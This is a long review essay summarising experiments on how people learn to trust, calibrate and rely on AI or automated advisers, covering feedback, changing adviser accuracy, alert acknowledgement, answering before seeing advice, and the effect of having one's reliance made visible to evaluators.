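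*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments with 126 participants each. People identified which of three American cities a photograph showed, saw an AI's answer with a confidence percentage, and answered again. Every version of the AI was right 70% of the time, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%. Everyone began with ten cases to get familiar with the AI, which came without feedback in the first experiment. In the second, participants learned after each case whether they had been right, and saw overall scores for the AI and themselves at the end. They had also read a statement that the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Both groups then did 30 more cases without feedback.

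In the first experiment, 26% of those who worked with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, compared with 74% in the second. By the paper's measures, people in the second experiment also accepted its wrong advice less often (32% against 41%), but they rejected its right advice more often (80% against 73%). The AI improved people's accuracy by 8.0 percentage points in the second experiment and 7.2 in the first, but the difference was not significant.

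The statement may have made people too suspicious. Its example was an AI that reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when this AI's real gap was 10. Someone who took 20 points off this AI's average confidence of 80% would expect it to be right on 60% of photographs, which is worse than the 65% that people averaged alone. The AI's true score should have corrected that impression, but it covered only ten cases. Because participants received the statement, the case-by-case feedback and the scores together, the experiments cannot show what feedback would have done alone.

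### How a strong description slows correction

A simple calculation shows how little ten cases can do against a confident description. Suppose a person hears that an adviser is 95% accurate and gives this the same weight as having watched it answer 20 cases, 19 of them correctly. They then see ten real cases, of which the adviser gets seven right and three wrong. Adding the imagined and real cases together gives

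(19 + 7) ÷ (20 + 10) = 26 ÷ 30, or about 87%

The adviser was right on 70% of the cases the person saw, but the person's estimate is still much closer to the described accuracy. If the adviser continued to be right 70% of the time, the estimate would fall to 80% after 30 real cases and to 75% after 80. If the person gave the description the weight of 200 cases instead of 20, the first ten real cases would lower the estimate only to 94%.

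Someone who is right 80% of the time alone will keep deferring to this adviser in disagreements until their estimate of the adviser's accuracy falls below 80%. Deferring will make them less accurate.

Slow correction can be reasonable. If the 95% figure came from a test on thousands of similar cases, ten new ones should hardly change it. But a 95% accurate adviser would make three or more errors in ten cases only about 1% of the time, so a person who sees that many might reasonably suspect that the test does not apply to these cases. Simply adding the new cases to the old ones ignores that possibility, because it treats the adviser's accuracy as fixed and every case as equally relevant.

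Stated accuracy can also be too low, and the person may then never collect the evidence that would correct it. In Barg-Walkow and Rogers's experiment, the people who had heard the low figure were the ones who went on misjudging the system.

### Learning what an AI's confidence is worth

Many AI systems report how confident they are in each answer, and this reported confidence is often too high. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) examined whether people can learn to correct for this. In each of 50 rounds, their 200 online participants watched moving coloured dots for a second, then saw which colour an AI judged to have more dots and how confident it was. They said whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence scores could help participants learn when the AI was right. The AI was right half the time.

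One group had an overconfident AI. It typically reported about 88% confidence when it was right and 50% when it was wrong, so the best policy was to disbelieve any answer given with less than about 75% confidence. Participants accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds and 19% in the last ten. They also accepted more of its right answers by the end, 92%, up from about 72% (a figure implied by their overall accuracy), so they had not just become more suspicious. People did about equally well with an underconfident AI.

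Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula for how likely a person thinks the AI is to be right:

log odds that the AI is right = b + w × log odds of its stated confidence

Here b is the person's baseline trust and w is how much weight they give the confidence score. After each round, the person compares the outcome with what they expected and adjusts both numbers. Participants started with an average b of 0.60 and w of 0.69. Someone with those values would take a stated confidence of 80% to mean an 83% chance of being right. If the AI then proved wrong, and they adjusted both numbers at an illustrative learning rate of 0.2, they would next take "80%" to mean 75%. The error would also change how they judge answers with other confidence scores. For example, they would take "50%" to mean 61%, down from 65%.

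The last group had an AI that was more often right when it reported low confidence. Their accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of them still hadn't learned the pattern by the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. These people ended up ignoring the confidence scores instead of reversing them. It seems much easier to learn that an AI overstates its confidence than to learn that it is more likely to be right when its confidence is low.

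These were very good conditions for learning. An AI that is wrong half the time makes about 25 errors in 50 rounds, while one that is right 95% of the time would make two or three. The confidence scores were also informative enough for an ideal user to judge the AI correctly 97% of the time, and participants did not have to judge the dots themselves. The result shows that people can learn to discount an overconfident adviser within minutes, but someone using an excellent adviser would need far longer to see as many errors.

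### Does feedback lead to better decisions?

The most encouraging result comes from *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022). In this study, 132 participants sorted 256 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. On three quarters of the photographs, they also saw an AI's classification, with darker green marking the categories in which the AI had higher confidence. They saw the right answer after every photograph. Each participant used one of three AIs, which were less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate.

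People improved with all three AIs, even the one that was less accurate than they were. They came close to an upper limit, which is the share of photographs that either the person or the AI would have classified correctly alone. To reach it, people would always have to know whether to believe themselves or the AI.

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that feedback helped people understand the AI's abilities well. Their other two explanations are that people are experts at recognising everyday objects and that rating their own confidence made them think. Because everyone received feedback, the experiment cannot separate the three explanations. Seeing the AI's uncertainty probably helped too.

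Even with feedback, people in Bartlett and McCarley's dot-colour experiments did worse than the aid. The photographs may have been easier to learn from because a person who makes out a bear in a noisy picture can be nearly certain of it, while a faint impression that a square is more orange than blue is never as convincing. With 16 categories, a person and an AI are also unlikely to make the same mistake independently, so their agreement is strong evidence that both are right.

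Feedback also contains less information about whom to follow than the number of cases suggests. If their errors are independent, a person who is right 84% of the time and an aid that is right 93% of the time will disagree on about 21 cases in 100. The aid will be right on 15 of these and the person on 6. They agree on the other 79, so those cases don't show which of them is the better judge. Someone who already has a high opinion of their own eyesight could easily remember the 6 cases they won and keep that opinion.

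People may learn more easily from feedback when they can compare their own accuracy directly with the adviser's. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, participants received feedback on their own performance and knew how accurate an algorithm was. When they had to request its help, most asked for it on the harder cases and ignored or overruled it on the easier ones. Shaw and Nave's chatbot users also did better when they received both feedback and payment.

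Summary scores helped doctors less. In a study of prostate cancer diagnosis from MRI images, clinicians first gave their own diagnosis, then saw an AI's prediction and made a final decision. After a break long enough for them to forget the cases, they received scores for their own first-round diagnoses, the AI's predictions and their final decisions. They then made a second round of diagnoses, this time seeing the AI's prediction from the start.

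In both rounds, the clinicians did better with the AI than alone but worse than the AI by itself, because they followed it too little. Receiving their scores did not significantly improve their results with the AI. Seeing the prediction first led them to follow it slightly more, but the order of the advice changed at the same time as they received their scores, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Since the scores did not significantly improve results, the most likely explanation is that doctors who know that the AI outperforms them still find reasons to overrule it in particular cases.

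### When the adviser's accuracy changes

An adviser may become less accurate because the weather changes, a sensor degrades or someone attacks the system. People who have learned its accuracy must then relearn it. Hutchinson, Farrell and colleagues (2021), in *Human Behavioral Response to Fluctuating Automation Reliability*, studied this with a simulated maritime display. Participants classified a vessel, saw an adviser's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the adviser's next recommendation would be correct.

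In a companion experiment by Hutchinson and colleagues, the aid was right 90% of the time for some participants and 60% for others, then 75% for everyone. Participants underestimated its accuracy at first. After the change, both groups' estimates moved towards 75% but did not reach it. Some of the underestimation may come from the response slider, which reset to 50% each time and could have pulled estimates of a good aid downwards.

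Among people who had started with the 60% aid, acceptance of the advice tracked the aid's true reliability more closely than their own estimates of it. This is possible because people also judge each recommendation by the vessel in front of them. A right answer often looks right once someone has suggested it, so people will accept more advice from a better aid even if they still underrate it. People also accepted more advice when they rated the aid above themselves.

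In another experiment, participants' estimates of the aid's reliability stayed lower after a period of poor performance, even once the aid had recovered. They were told that it had been 90% reliable in the past. It was 90% reliable for the first 40 vessels, fell to 70%, 50% or 30% for the next 40, and returned to 90% for the last 80. The lower estimates need not be an overreaction, because someone who counted every case equally would also have been slow to raise their estimate again. With the largest drop, the aid was right on 120 of the 160 vessels, or 75%, so that person would also have finished well below 90%.

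Members of the same team later fitted several models of learning to the estimates of 240 participants in these experiments. The one that did best overall is a version of the "delta rule", in which a person moves their estimate part of the way towards each new outcome:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the old estimate is 90%, one error lowers it to 85.5% at a learning rate of 0.05 and to 63% at 0.3. In the best-fitting version, people keep both a slow and a fast estimate. They normally use the slow one but switch to the fast one when the two are far apart, since a large gap suggests that something has changed. This version allows for both people's strong reactions to the aid's latest answer and estimates that reflected its performance over a long period, two findings that seem to conflict.

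A model that counts every case equally, as in the earlier calculation, described few people well. Participants also differed a great deal. In some conditions, a model in which people learned nothing best described nearly half of those the analysis could clearly classify. These models describe what people believed about the aid and do not directly show how often they followed it.

*Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) reports four experiments in which advice got worse without warning. The 131 participants classified geometric shapes, or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated, first alone and later with advice. The advice was right 90% of the time for 72 cases, then 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks of 24, then 90% again for the last 72. The procedure included no feedback on the cases with advice, so participants had to notice the decline themselves.

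People noticed the decline in the adviser's accuracy, but not immediately. Their ratings of trust did not change detectably after the first drop, to 75%, but fell after the blocks at 60% and 45%. Trust did not recover when the adviser's accuracy did. (According to the paper's abstract, trust rose after the decline, but this contradicts the paper's own results.) However, people's sensitivity, which was about 2.0 before the decline and 1.3 to 1.4 during it, returned to 2.0 afterwards, and they reported using the advice as much as they had at the start.

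A sensitivity of 2.0 corresponds to about 84% accuracy if people had no leaning towards either answer, whereas copying the AI would have scored 90%. During the bad spell, a sensitivity of 1.3 to 1.4 corresponds to about 75%, whereas copying would have scored 60%. So people underused the good advice and were partly protected from the bad advice. There was no sign that the bad spell changed how they used good advice later. Telling half of them beforehand to stay sceptical slightly reduced the benefit they got from right advice and gave no clear protection against wrong advice.

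### Trust that does not follow accuracy

Two similar experiments from Dalhousie University in Canada differ mainly in whether people received feedback. In both, 80 online participants judged 300 images that were 51% one colour and 49% another. The aid's accuracy either rose from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points or fell from 100% to 50%, and participants rated their trust in it after every ten images.

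An experiment in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) gave participants no feedback. Trust stayed flat both in the group whose aid became more accurate and in the group whose aid became less accurate. The switch rate, however, rose by an estimated 2 percentage points with each ten-point improvement in accuracy and fell by an estimated 3 with each ten-point decline. Neither trend was significant by itself, but the difference between them was.

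This need not mean that people had learned how good the aid was. When an aid is always right, the person is wrong in every disagreement, but when it is right half the time, the person is right in most of them. People tend to be less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so they would switch more often with the better aid even without knowing it was better.

In the second experiment of *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025), people saw the right answer after every image. Their trust still did not follow the aid's accuracy. People who started with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout, even when it had become no better than chance and the other group's aid had become perfect. Their accuracy also rose and fell more closely with the aid's, which suggests that they relied on it more.

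Holland and Neyedli propose that feedback kept trust stable, because trust had declined in an earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues that gave no feedback. But trust was also stable in the 2024 experiment, which gave no feedback, so something else must explain at least part of the stability. People rated the general statement "I can trust the automated system", which may be a poor measure of how accurate they thought the aid was at that moment. By contrast, Yu and colleagues (2019) found that trust in a simple decision task started at different levels but came to approximate the system's accuracy after repeated use.

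### Blaming the wrong adviser

Delayed feedback creates a further difficulty when there is more than one adviser. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 video game players commanded a naval force with two AI advisers. One recommended how many aircraft should defend the player's carrier, and the other how many should attack the enemy's. Each player played six games, making up to seven decisions per game with 30 seconds for each, and saw a final score at the end of each game.

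The timing of the defence mattered most for the score. Sending defenders late and gradually worked best, but the defence adviser recommended sending them immediately and in a batch. After a bad game, players often kept their defensive strategy and instead delayed their attack, against the other AI's advice. They did this much less often after a good game. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong decisions, and so the wrong adviser, for their losses.

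The players' behaviour fits that account, but they may have had other reasons for it. Holding aircraft back from an attack is a natural precaution for someone who has just lost a carrier, whichever adviser they blame. The study also had no comparison group with immediate feedback. Feedback was not entirely delayed either, because players could see a running score during play, though they could not tell which decision had changed it.

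The final scores were also a misleading guide to the advisers' quality. Players had poorly trained AIs in the easy games and fully trained AIs in the harder ones, and scores were higher in the easy games. Anyone who judged the advisers by these scores would have tended to prefer the worse ones. A hospital could make the same mistake if it gave routine scans to a weak system and difficult scans to a strong one, then compared their records.

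### Does one visible error destroy trust?

The "perfect automation schema" predicts that a single error will sharply reduce trust, at least among people who expect a machine to be flawless. The earlier calculation predicts a more moderate effect that depends on how strongly people hold their initial belief. If a person's belief in 95% accuracy carries as much weight as 20 observed cases, one error lowers their estimate to 90% (19 ÷ 21). If it carries the weight of only two cases, the same error lowers the estimate to 63% (1.9 ÷ 3). A single error should therefore do the most damage when people expect high accuracy but have little reason to believe in it.

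Holland and Neyedli's second experiment is a good test because half the participants saw 50 right answers in a row before the aid began to make mistakes. It made about five errors in the next 50 images, and feedback revealed each one. Average trust did not change significantly from block to block, then or later. The analysis could have missed a brief dip after the first error. There might have been one, since people in the maritime experiments lowered their estimates immediately after wrong advice, though they raised them again as right answers followed.

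In *Interacting with fallible AI*, the first drop in quality had no detectable effect on trust, though without feedback participants may have missed some of the errors. Beck and colleagues' participants, who were unaffected by early errors, may also have missed some. The aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found came after people had watched a series of forecasts rather than a single error.

Longer exposure to a poor adviser did more lasting harm to people's estimates of the maritime aid and, in *Interacting with fallible AI*, to their trust.

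## Confirming advice, answering before it, and being seen to follow it

Feedback works slowly when an adviser is rarely wrong. Another way to influence reliance is to change what people do with each piece of advice as it arrives, for example by making them acknowledge it. This can mean confirming that they have read it, responding to it after committing to their own judgement, or having other people know that they followed it.

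Having to confirm advice may make people pay attention, but with enough repetition they may confirm it by reflex. Answering before they see the advice gives people an independent opinion to compare with it, though they may then defend that opinion when it is wrong. When others can see whether they follow the advice, people may be more careful because they can be held to account, or they may avoid good advice because following it looks weak.

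### Confirming that one has read the advice

Having to confirm the advice should mainly help people who would otherwise miss it. Suppose someone who is right 70% of the time alone overlooks a 93% accurate adviser's answer in one case out of ten and copies it in the rest. They would score 90.7%, and noticing every answer would raise this to 93%. They would also copy more of the adviser's mistakes, because pressing a key to confirm an answer does not help them tell whether it is right.

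On British trains, the Automatic Warning System sounds an alarm that the driver must cancel to acknowledge it, and a visual reminder then stays on display. In *Analysing and modelling train driver performance*, McLeod, Walker and colleagues describe drivers who cancelled warnings and still passed a red signal. Before the Watford Junction crash in 1996, the driver acknowledged two warnings but did not brake for the red signal. The driver in the 1989 Purley crash must also have cancelled two. They cite a railway writer who warned that cancelling could become a reflex when a driver meets one yellow signal after another.

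The alarm did not distinguish well between the conditions that could set it off, so cancelling it showed only that the driver had heard a sound. But because accidents are a biased sample, they can show that confirmation sometimes fails but not how often it fails or whether drivers would do better without it.

*Evaluation of Habituation to Alerts in Locomotive Cabs* (Ozdemir, Pirooz and colleagues, 2024) summarises a study of Italian railways in which many experienced drivers kept a finger on the acknowledgement button, ready to silence the alert as soon as it sounded. Many pressed it without looking at the display that explained the alert. These alerts were typically uninformative and inaccurate, so drivers had little reason to read them. People have more reason to read an adviser's answers when each case gets a new answer that is usually correct.

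Ozdemir and colleagues also tested nine American train drivers in a simulator for four to six hours each. In more than 43 hours of video, they found no sign that drivers responded less strongly to an alert after many repetitions (habituation). This is a weak test, since nine volunteers on camera may have been more attentive than drivers on an ordinary shift. The researchers recommend repeating the study on real locomotives.

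A more demanding kind of acknowledgement requires people to show that they know what the message was. McLeod and colleagues mention an experimental warning system that effectively made drivers report which signal they were approaching. They add that an occasional message requiring an answer can often prevent attention from declining during long periods of watching. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants had to select the features that an AI had highlighted before giving their final answer. Because this was part of the standard procedure, the experiment can't show whether it changed their reliance on the AI.

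No published experiment seems to have isolated bare confirmation in a speeded categorisation task with an AI adviser. A good one would need at least four groups with the same cases and deadline:

- people without advice
- people with advice and nothing to confirm
- people who press a key to confirm that they have read the advice
- people with advice who press a key when a neutral symbol appears

Any extra key press leaves less time for the case itself, so without the neutral-symbol group, researchers could mistake the effect of lost time for an effect of confirming the advice. Surprise questions about the adviser's latest answer would show whether people had read it, and comparing early cases with late ones would show whether confirming had become a reflex.

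The experiment would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the acceptance of wrong advice, researchers would need about 350 cases of wrong advice per group. With a 93% accurate adviser, each group would need 50 people judging 100 cases each, and more people if some are consistently more trusting than others.

### Answering before seeing the advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied "cognitive forcing" to AI advice. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs are used to interrupt quick judgements. Some earlier experiments had already asked people to answer before seeing the AI's advice, but Buçinca and colleagues treated this as one of several ways to make people think.

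Its 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw them only after clicking, giving their own answer, or waiting 30 seconds. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove. The middle row is calculated from the other two.

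| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on this choice from 64% to 48%. But people still did much worse on these meals than people without AI, and overall performance did not improve. Performance rose by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and fell by about 5 points when it was right, but the AI was right three times as often, so the loss nearly cancelled out the gain. If the same gain and loss applied to a 93% accurate adviser, cognitive forcing would lower accuracy by about 3 points.

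The results also combine all three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly, so they don't isolate the effect of answering first. The more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong, which suggests that the protective designs may be unpopular.

Buçinca and colleagues report that cognitive forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others. This is true of the complete decision, which included choosing a replacement. On meals where the AI was wrong, success rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such thinking and from 3% to 6% among the rest. But both groups gained substantially on the choice of what to remove, by 21 and 17 percentage points respectively.

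Specialists can be very reluctant to change a first answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's results immediately, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. Those eight changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of the answers on which they and the AI had disagreed.

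Some of this stubbornness was justified, because only about half of the findings that the AI flagged were present, judging by the majority vote of other radiologists. But the eight also reported findings that the AI had not flagged, and they withdrew only 18 of these. The paper's figures imply that about 750 remained in their final diagnoses and that at least four in five of those were false alarms.

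Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who gave an answer before seeing them. On the findings that radiologists were least likely to disagree about, those who saw the results from the start were more accurate when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91% and 90%. The groups were too small for the experiment to detect a modest difference.

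Three face-matching experiments varied the timing of advice in other ways. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, used an AI that was right on 92.5% of pairs. Participants knew the AI could be wrong but not how often, and they had no deadline.

In the first experiment, 80 people either saw the AI's answer with every pair or could request it by pressing a key. When they had to request it, they did so on only 26.5% of pairs. Having to ask did not change overall accuracy. It made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right, because they sometimes went without help they needed, and somewhat more accurate when the AI was wrong, though this improvement was not significant. People followed the answer more often when they asked for it than when it appeared automatically, presumably because they asked when they were unsure.

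In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer, and in one condition they could also request a score for how similar the two faces were. They requested it on 12.6% of pairs, and followed the AI less often on those pairs. They seem to have asked for the score when they already doubted the answer, and seeing the score did not remove their doubts even when the AI was right.

The third experiment had 86 participants. In one condition they saw the AI's answer with the faces. In another they answered first, saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs, and could then switch. These figures are calculated from the paper's breakdown of responses:

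| | Advice with the faces | Advice only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer differed from the AI's when it was right | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Final answer matched the AI's when it was wrong | 28% | 38% |
| Final accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Their first two experiments give this some support, but the third showed nearly the opposite. In it, people who answered first made better use of correct advice and were more likely to end up sharing the AI's mistakes.

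The paper describes over-reliance as lower in this condition because it counts only wrong advice that people saw and accepted. On 26% of the pairs that the AI got wrong, people made the same mistake in their first answer. They received no advice on these pairs, so nothing prompted them to reconsider. They switched to the AI's mistake on another 12%. Each condition included only three of the AI's errors per person, so these percentages are rough.

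Participants were good at deciding when to switch. They switched in 43.6% of disagreements, accepting 59% of the right answers they saw and 16% of the wrong ones. Their final accuracy was slightly above the 92.5% they would have scored by copying the AI. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of advice.

Answering before seeing an AI's advice can protect people from over-relying on it, but a persuasive explanation can undo that protection. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), some people answered first and then read why the AI's choice was better than their own. They over-relied on the AI about as much as people who saw an ordinary explanation with the advice. The researchers suggest that an argument aimed at someone's own choice is harder to resist, even when the AI is wrong.

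### Being seen to follow the advice

Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested the effect of being seen to follow AI advice in a real labour market. He hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. For each image, workers gave an answer, saw an AI's answer, and could switch if the two differed. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time.

A human resources specialist then scored the workers, and higher scores improved their chances of being invited back at double the pay. A third of the workers knew the specialist would see only their final accuracy, while the rest knew the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

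| | Reliance private | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched, share of all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, share of disagreements | 64% | 56% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Making reliance visible therefore led workers to switch about two fewer times in 50 images and to lose between one and two correct answers. Both groups would have done better by copying the AI every time. Workers whose reliance was visible also spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, a difference of borderline significance, but those answers were no more accurate.

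Almog's model of the decision explains how a penalty for reliance should affect it. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch whenever their confidence in their own answer is below the AI's accuracy, κ. If an evaluator also penalises switching, the cut-off becomes

cut-off = κ − λ

where λ is the penalty for one switch, measured in correct answers. With κ at 85% and λ at 0.36, a worker should switch only when they are less than 49% sure of their own answer. Such a worker gives up the least valuable switches first, and none of these costs more than 0.36 of a correct answer on average.

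The real workers were much less selective. They lost about 0.63 of a correct answer for every switch they gave up (2.7 ÷ 4.3). Almog found that their loss was almost the same as if they had randomly rejected 14% of the advice they would otherwise have accepted.

The 0.36 figure comes from a later part of the experiment, in which 93 returning workers rated other workers' records. These raters earned more if the person they were paired with did well at the same AI-assisted task, so they had reason to care only about accuracy. But each extra percentage point of switching lowered a rating by 0.36 points, while each point of accuracy raised it by 1. Workers were right to expect some penalty for switching, but they overreacted to it. By these weights, switching 4.3 percentage points less often would raise their rating by about 1.5 points, while the lost accuracy would lower it by 2.7. The specialist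 who actually scored them may have used different weights.

To reassure them, half of the workers whose reliance was visible were also told that the specialist knew about their strong records on the platform, but they cut their reliance as much as the other half did. All workers knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate the workers would be at the same task with the same kind of help.

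To find out what workers feared, Almog let them choose a compliment for their public profile. When the profile was also going to mention their AI use, 25.8% chose praise for confidence in their own judgement, compared with 11.9% when it was not. The instructions may have increased the difference by suggesting that the compliment could offset concerns about heavy AI use, but they did not favour confidence over effort or skill.

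Visibility may have the opposite effect in other workplaces. If a manager reviews every case in which an employee overruled the machine, the employee may find it safest to agree with it. Almog's model allows for this, since λ is negative when an evaluator rewards reliance. Making reliance visible differs from making people accountable for their results, which had no significant effect on Mosier and colleagues' pilots. Almog's workers were accountable for their accuracy in every condition, and only the visibility of their switching varied.

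### What a short deadline leaves room for

If a person has two seconds per case, a key press that takes a third of a second uses a sixth of the time. Gaze could replace the key press. In *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms*, operators could acknowledge alarms by looking at them. They found this more usable, but it did not detectably improve their performance on a concurrent task. Gaze also shows only where someone looked, not whether they understood what they saw.

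Speeded decisions leave no time for a 30-second wait, and usually not enough for a full first answer. The air traffic decisions in Strickland and colleagues' experiments took about two seconds even without a second answer. Swaroop and colleagues allowed much more time for their logic puzzles, recommending 60 seconds for each puzzle and 20 for revising a first answer. Under time pressure, people who answered first over-relied on 44% of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations, compared with 59% for people who saw the advice at the start. But answering first took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41, and the two groups' average scores were almost the same (0.76 and 0.74 out of 1).

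At those speeds, people earn about 17 points in 20 minutes if they answer before seeing the advice, and about 22 if they see it at the start. Asking for a first answer may still be worthwhile for some people and some cases. In an exploratory analysis, it raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70% among people who tended to over-rely on advice.

Showing advice only when it disagrees with a person's first answer takes less time on average. In the third face-matching experiment, people had to answer again on only about 15% of pairs. But the pairs they got wrong at first were probably among the hardest, so a deadline that suits the average case could still be too short for the cases that matter most.

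People in time-critical jobs may not want extra steps either. In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, most preferred automation that cannot act without their explicit consent, but under high time pressure or workload their preferences shifted towards automation that can act on its own. These preferences are not evidence of which kind of automation works best.

Letting others see whether people follow the advice takes no extra time, so it can be done under any deadline. Workers in Almog's study took about 21 seconds to give a first answer and another 10 when the AI disagreed, which left them plenty of time to worry about how following it would look. People with two seconds might not think about an observer on each case, but they could decide beforehand to follow the adviser less. Concurrent advice would also give them less reason to worry, because agreement alone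 doesn't show that they copied the advice.
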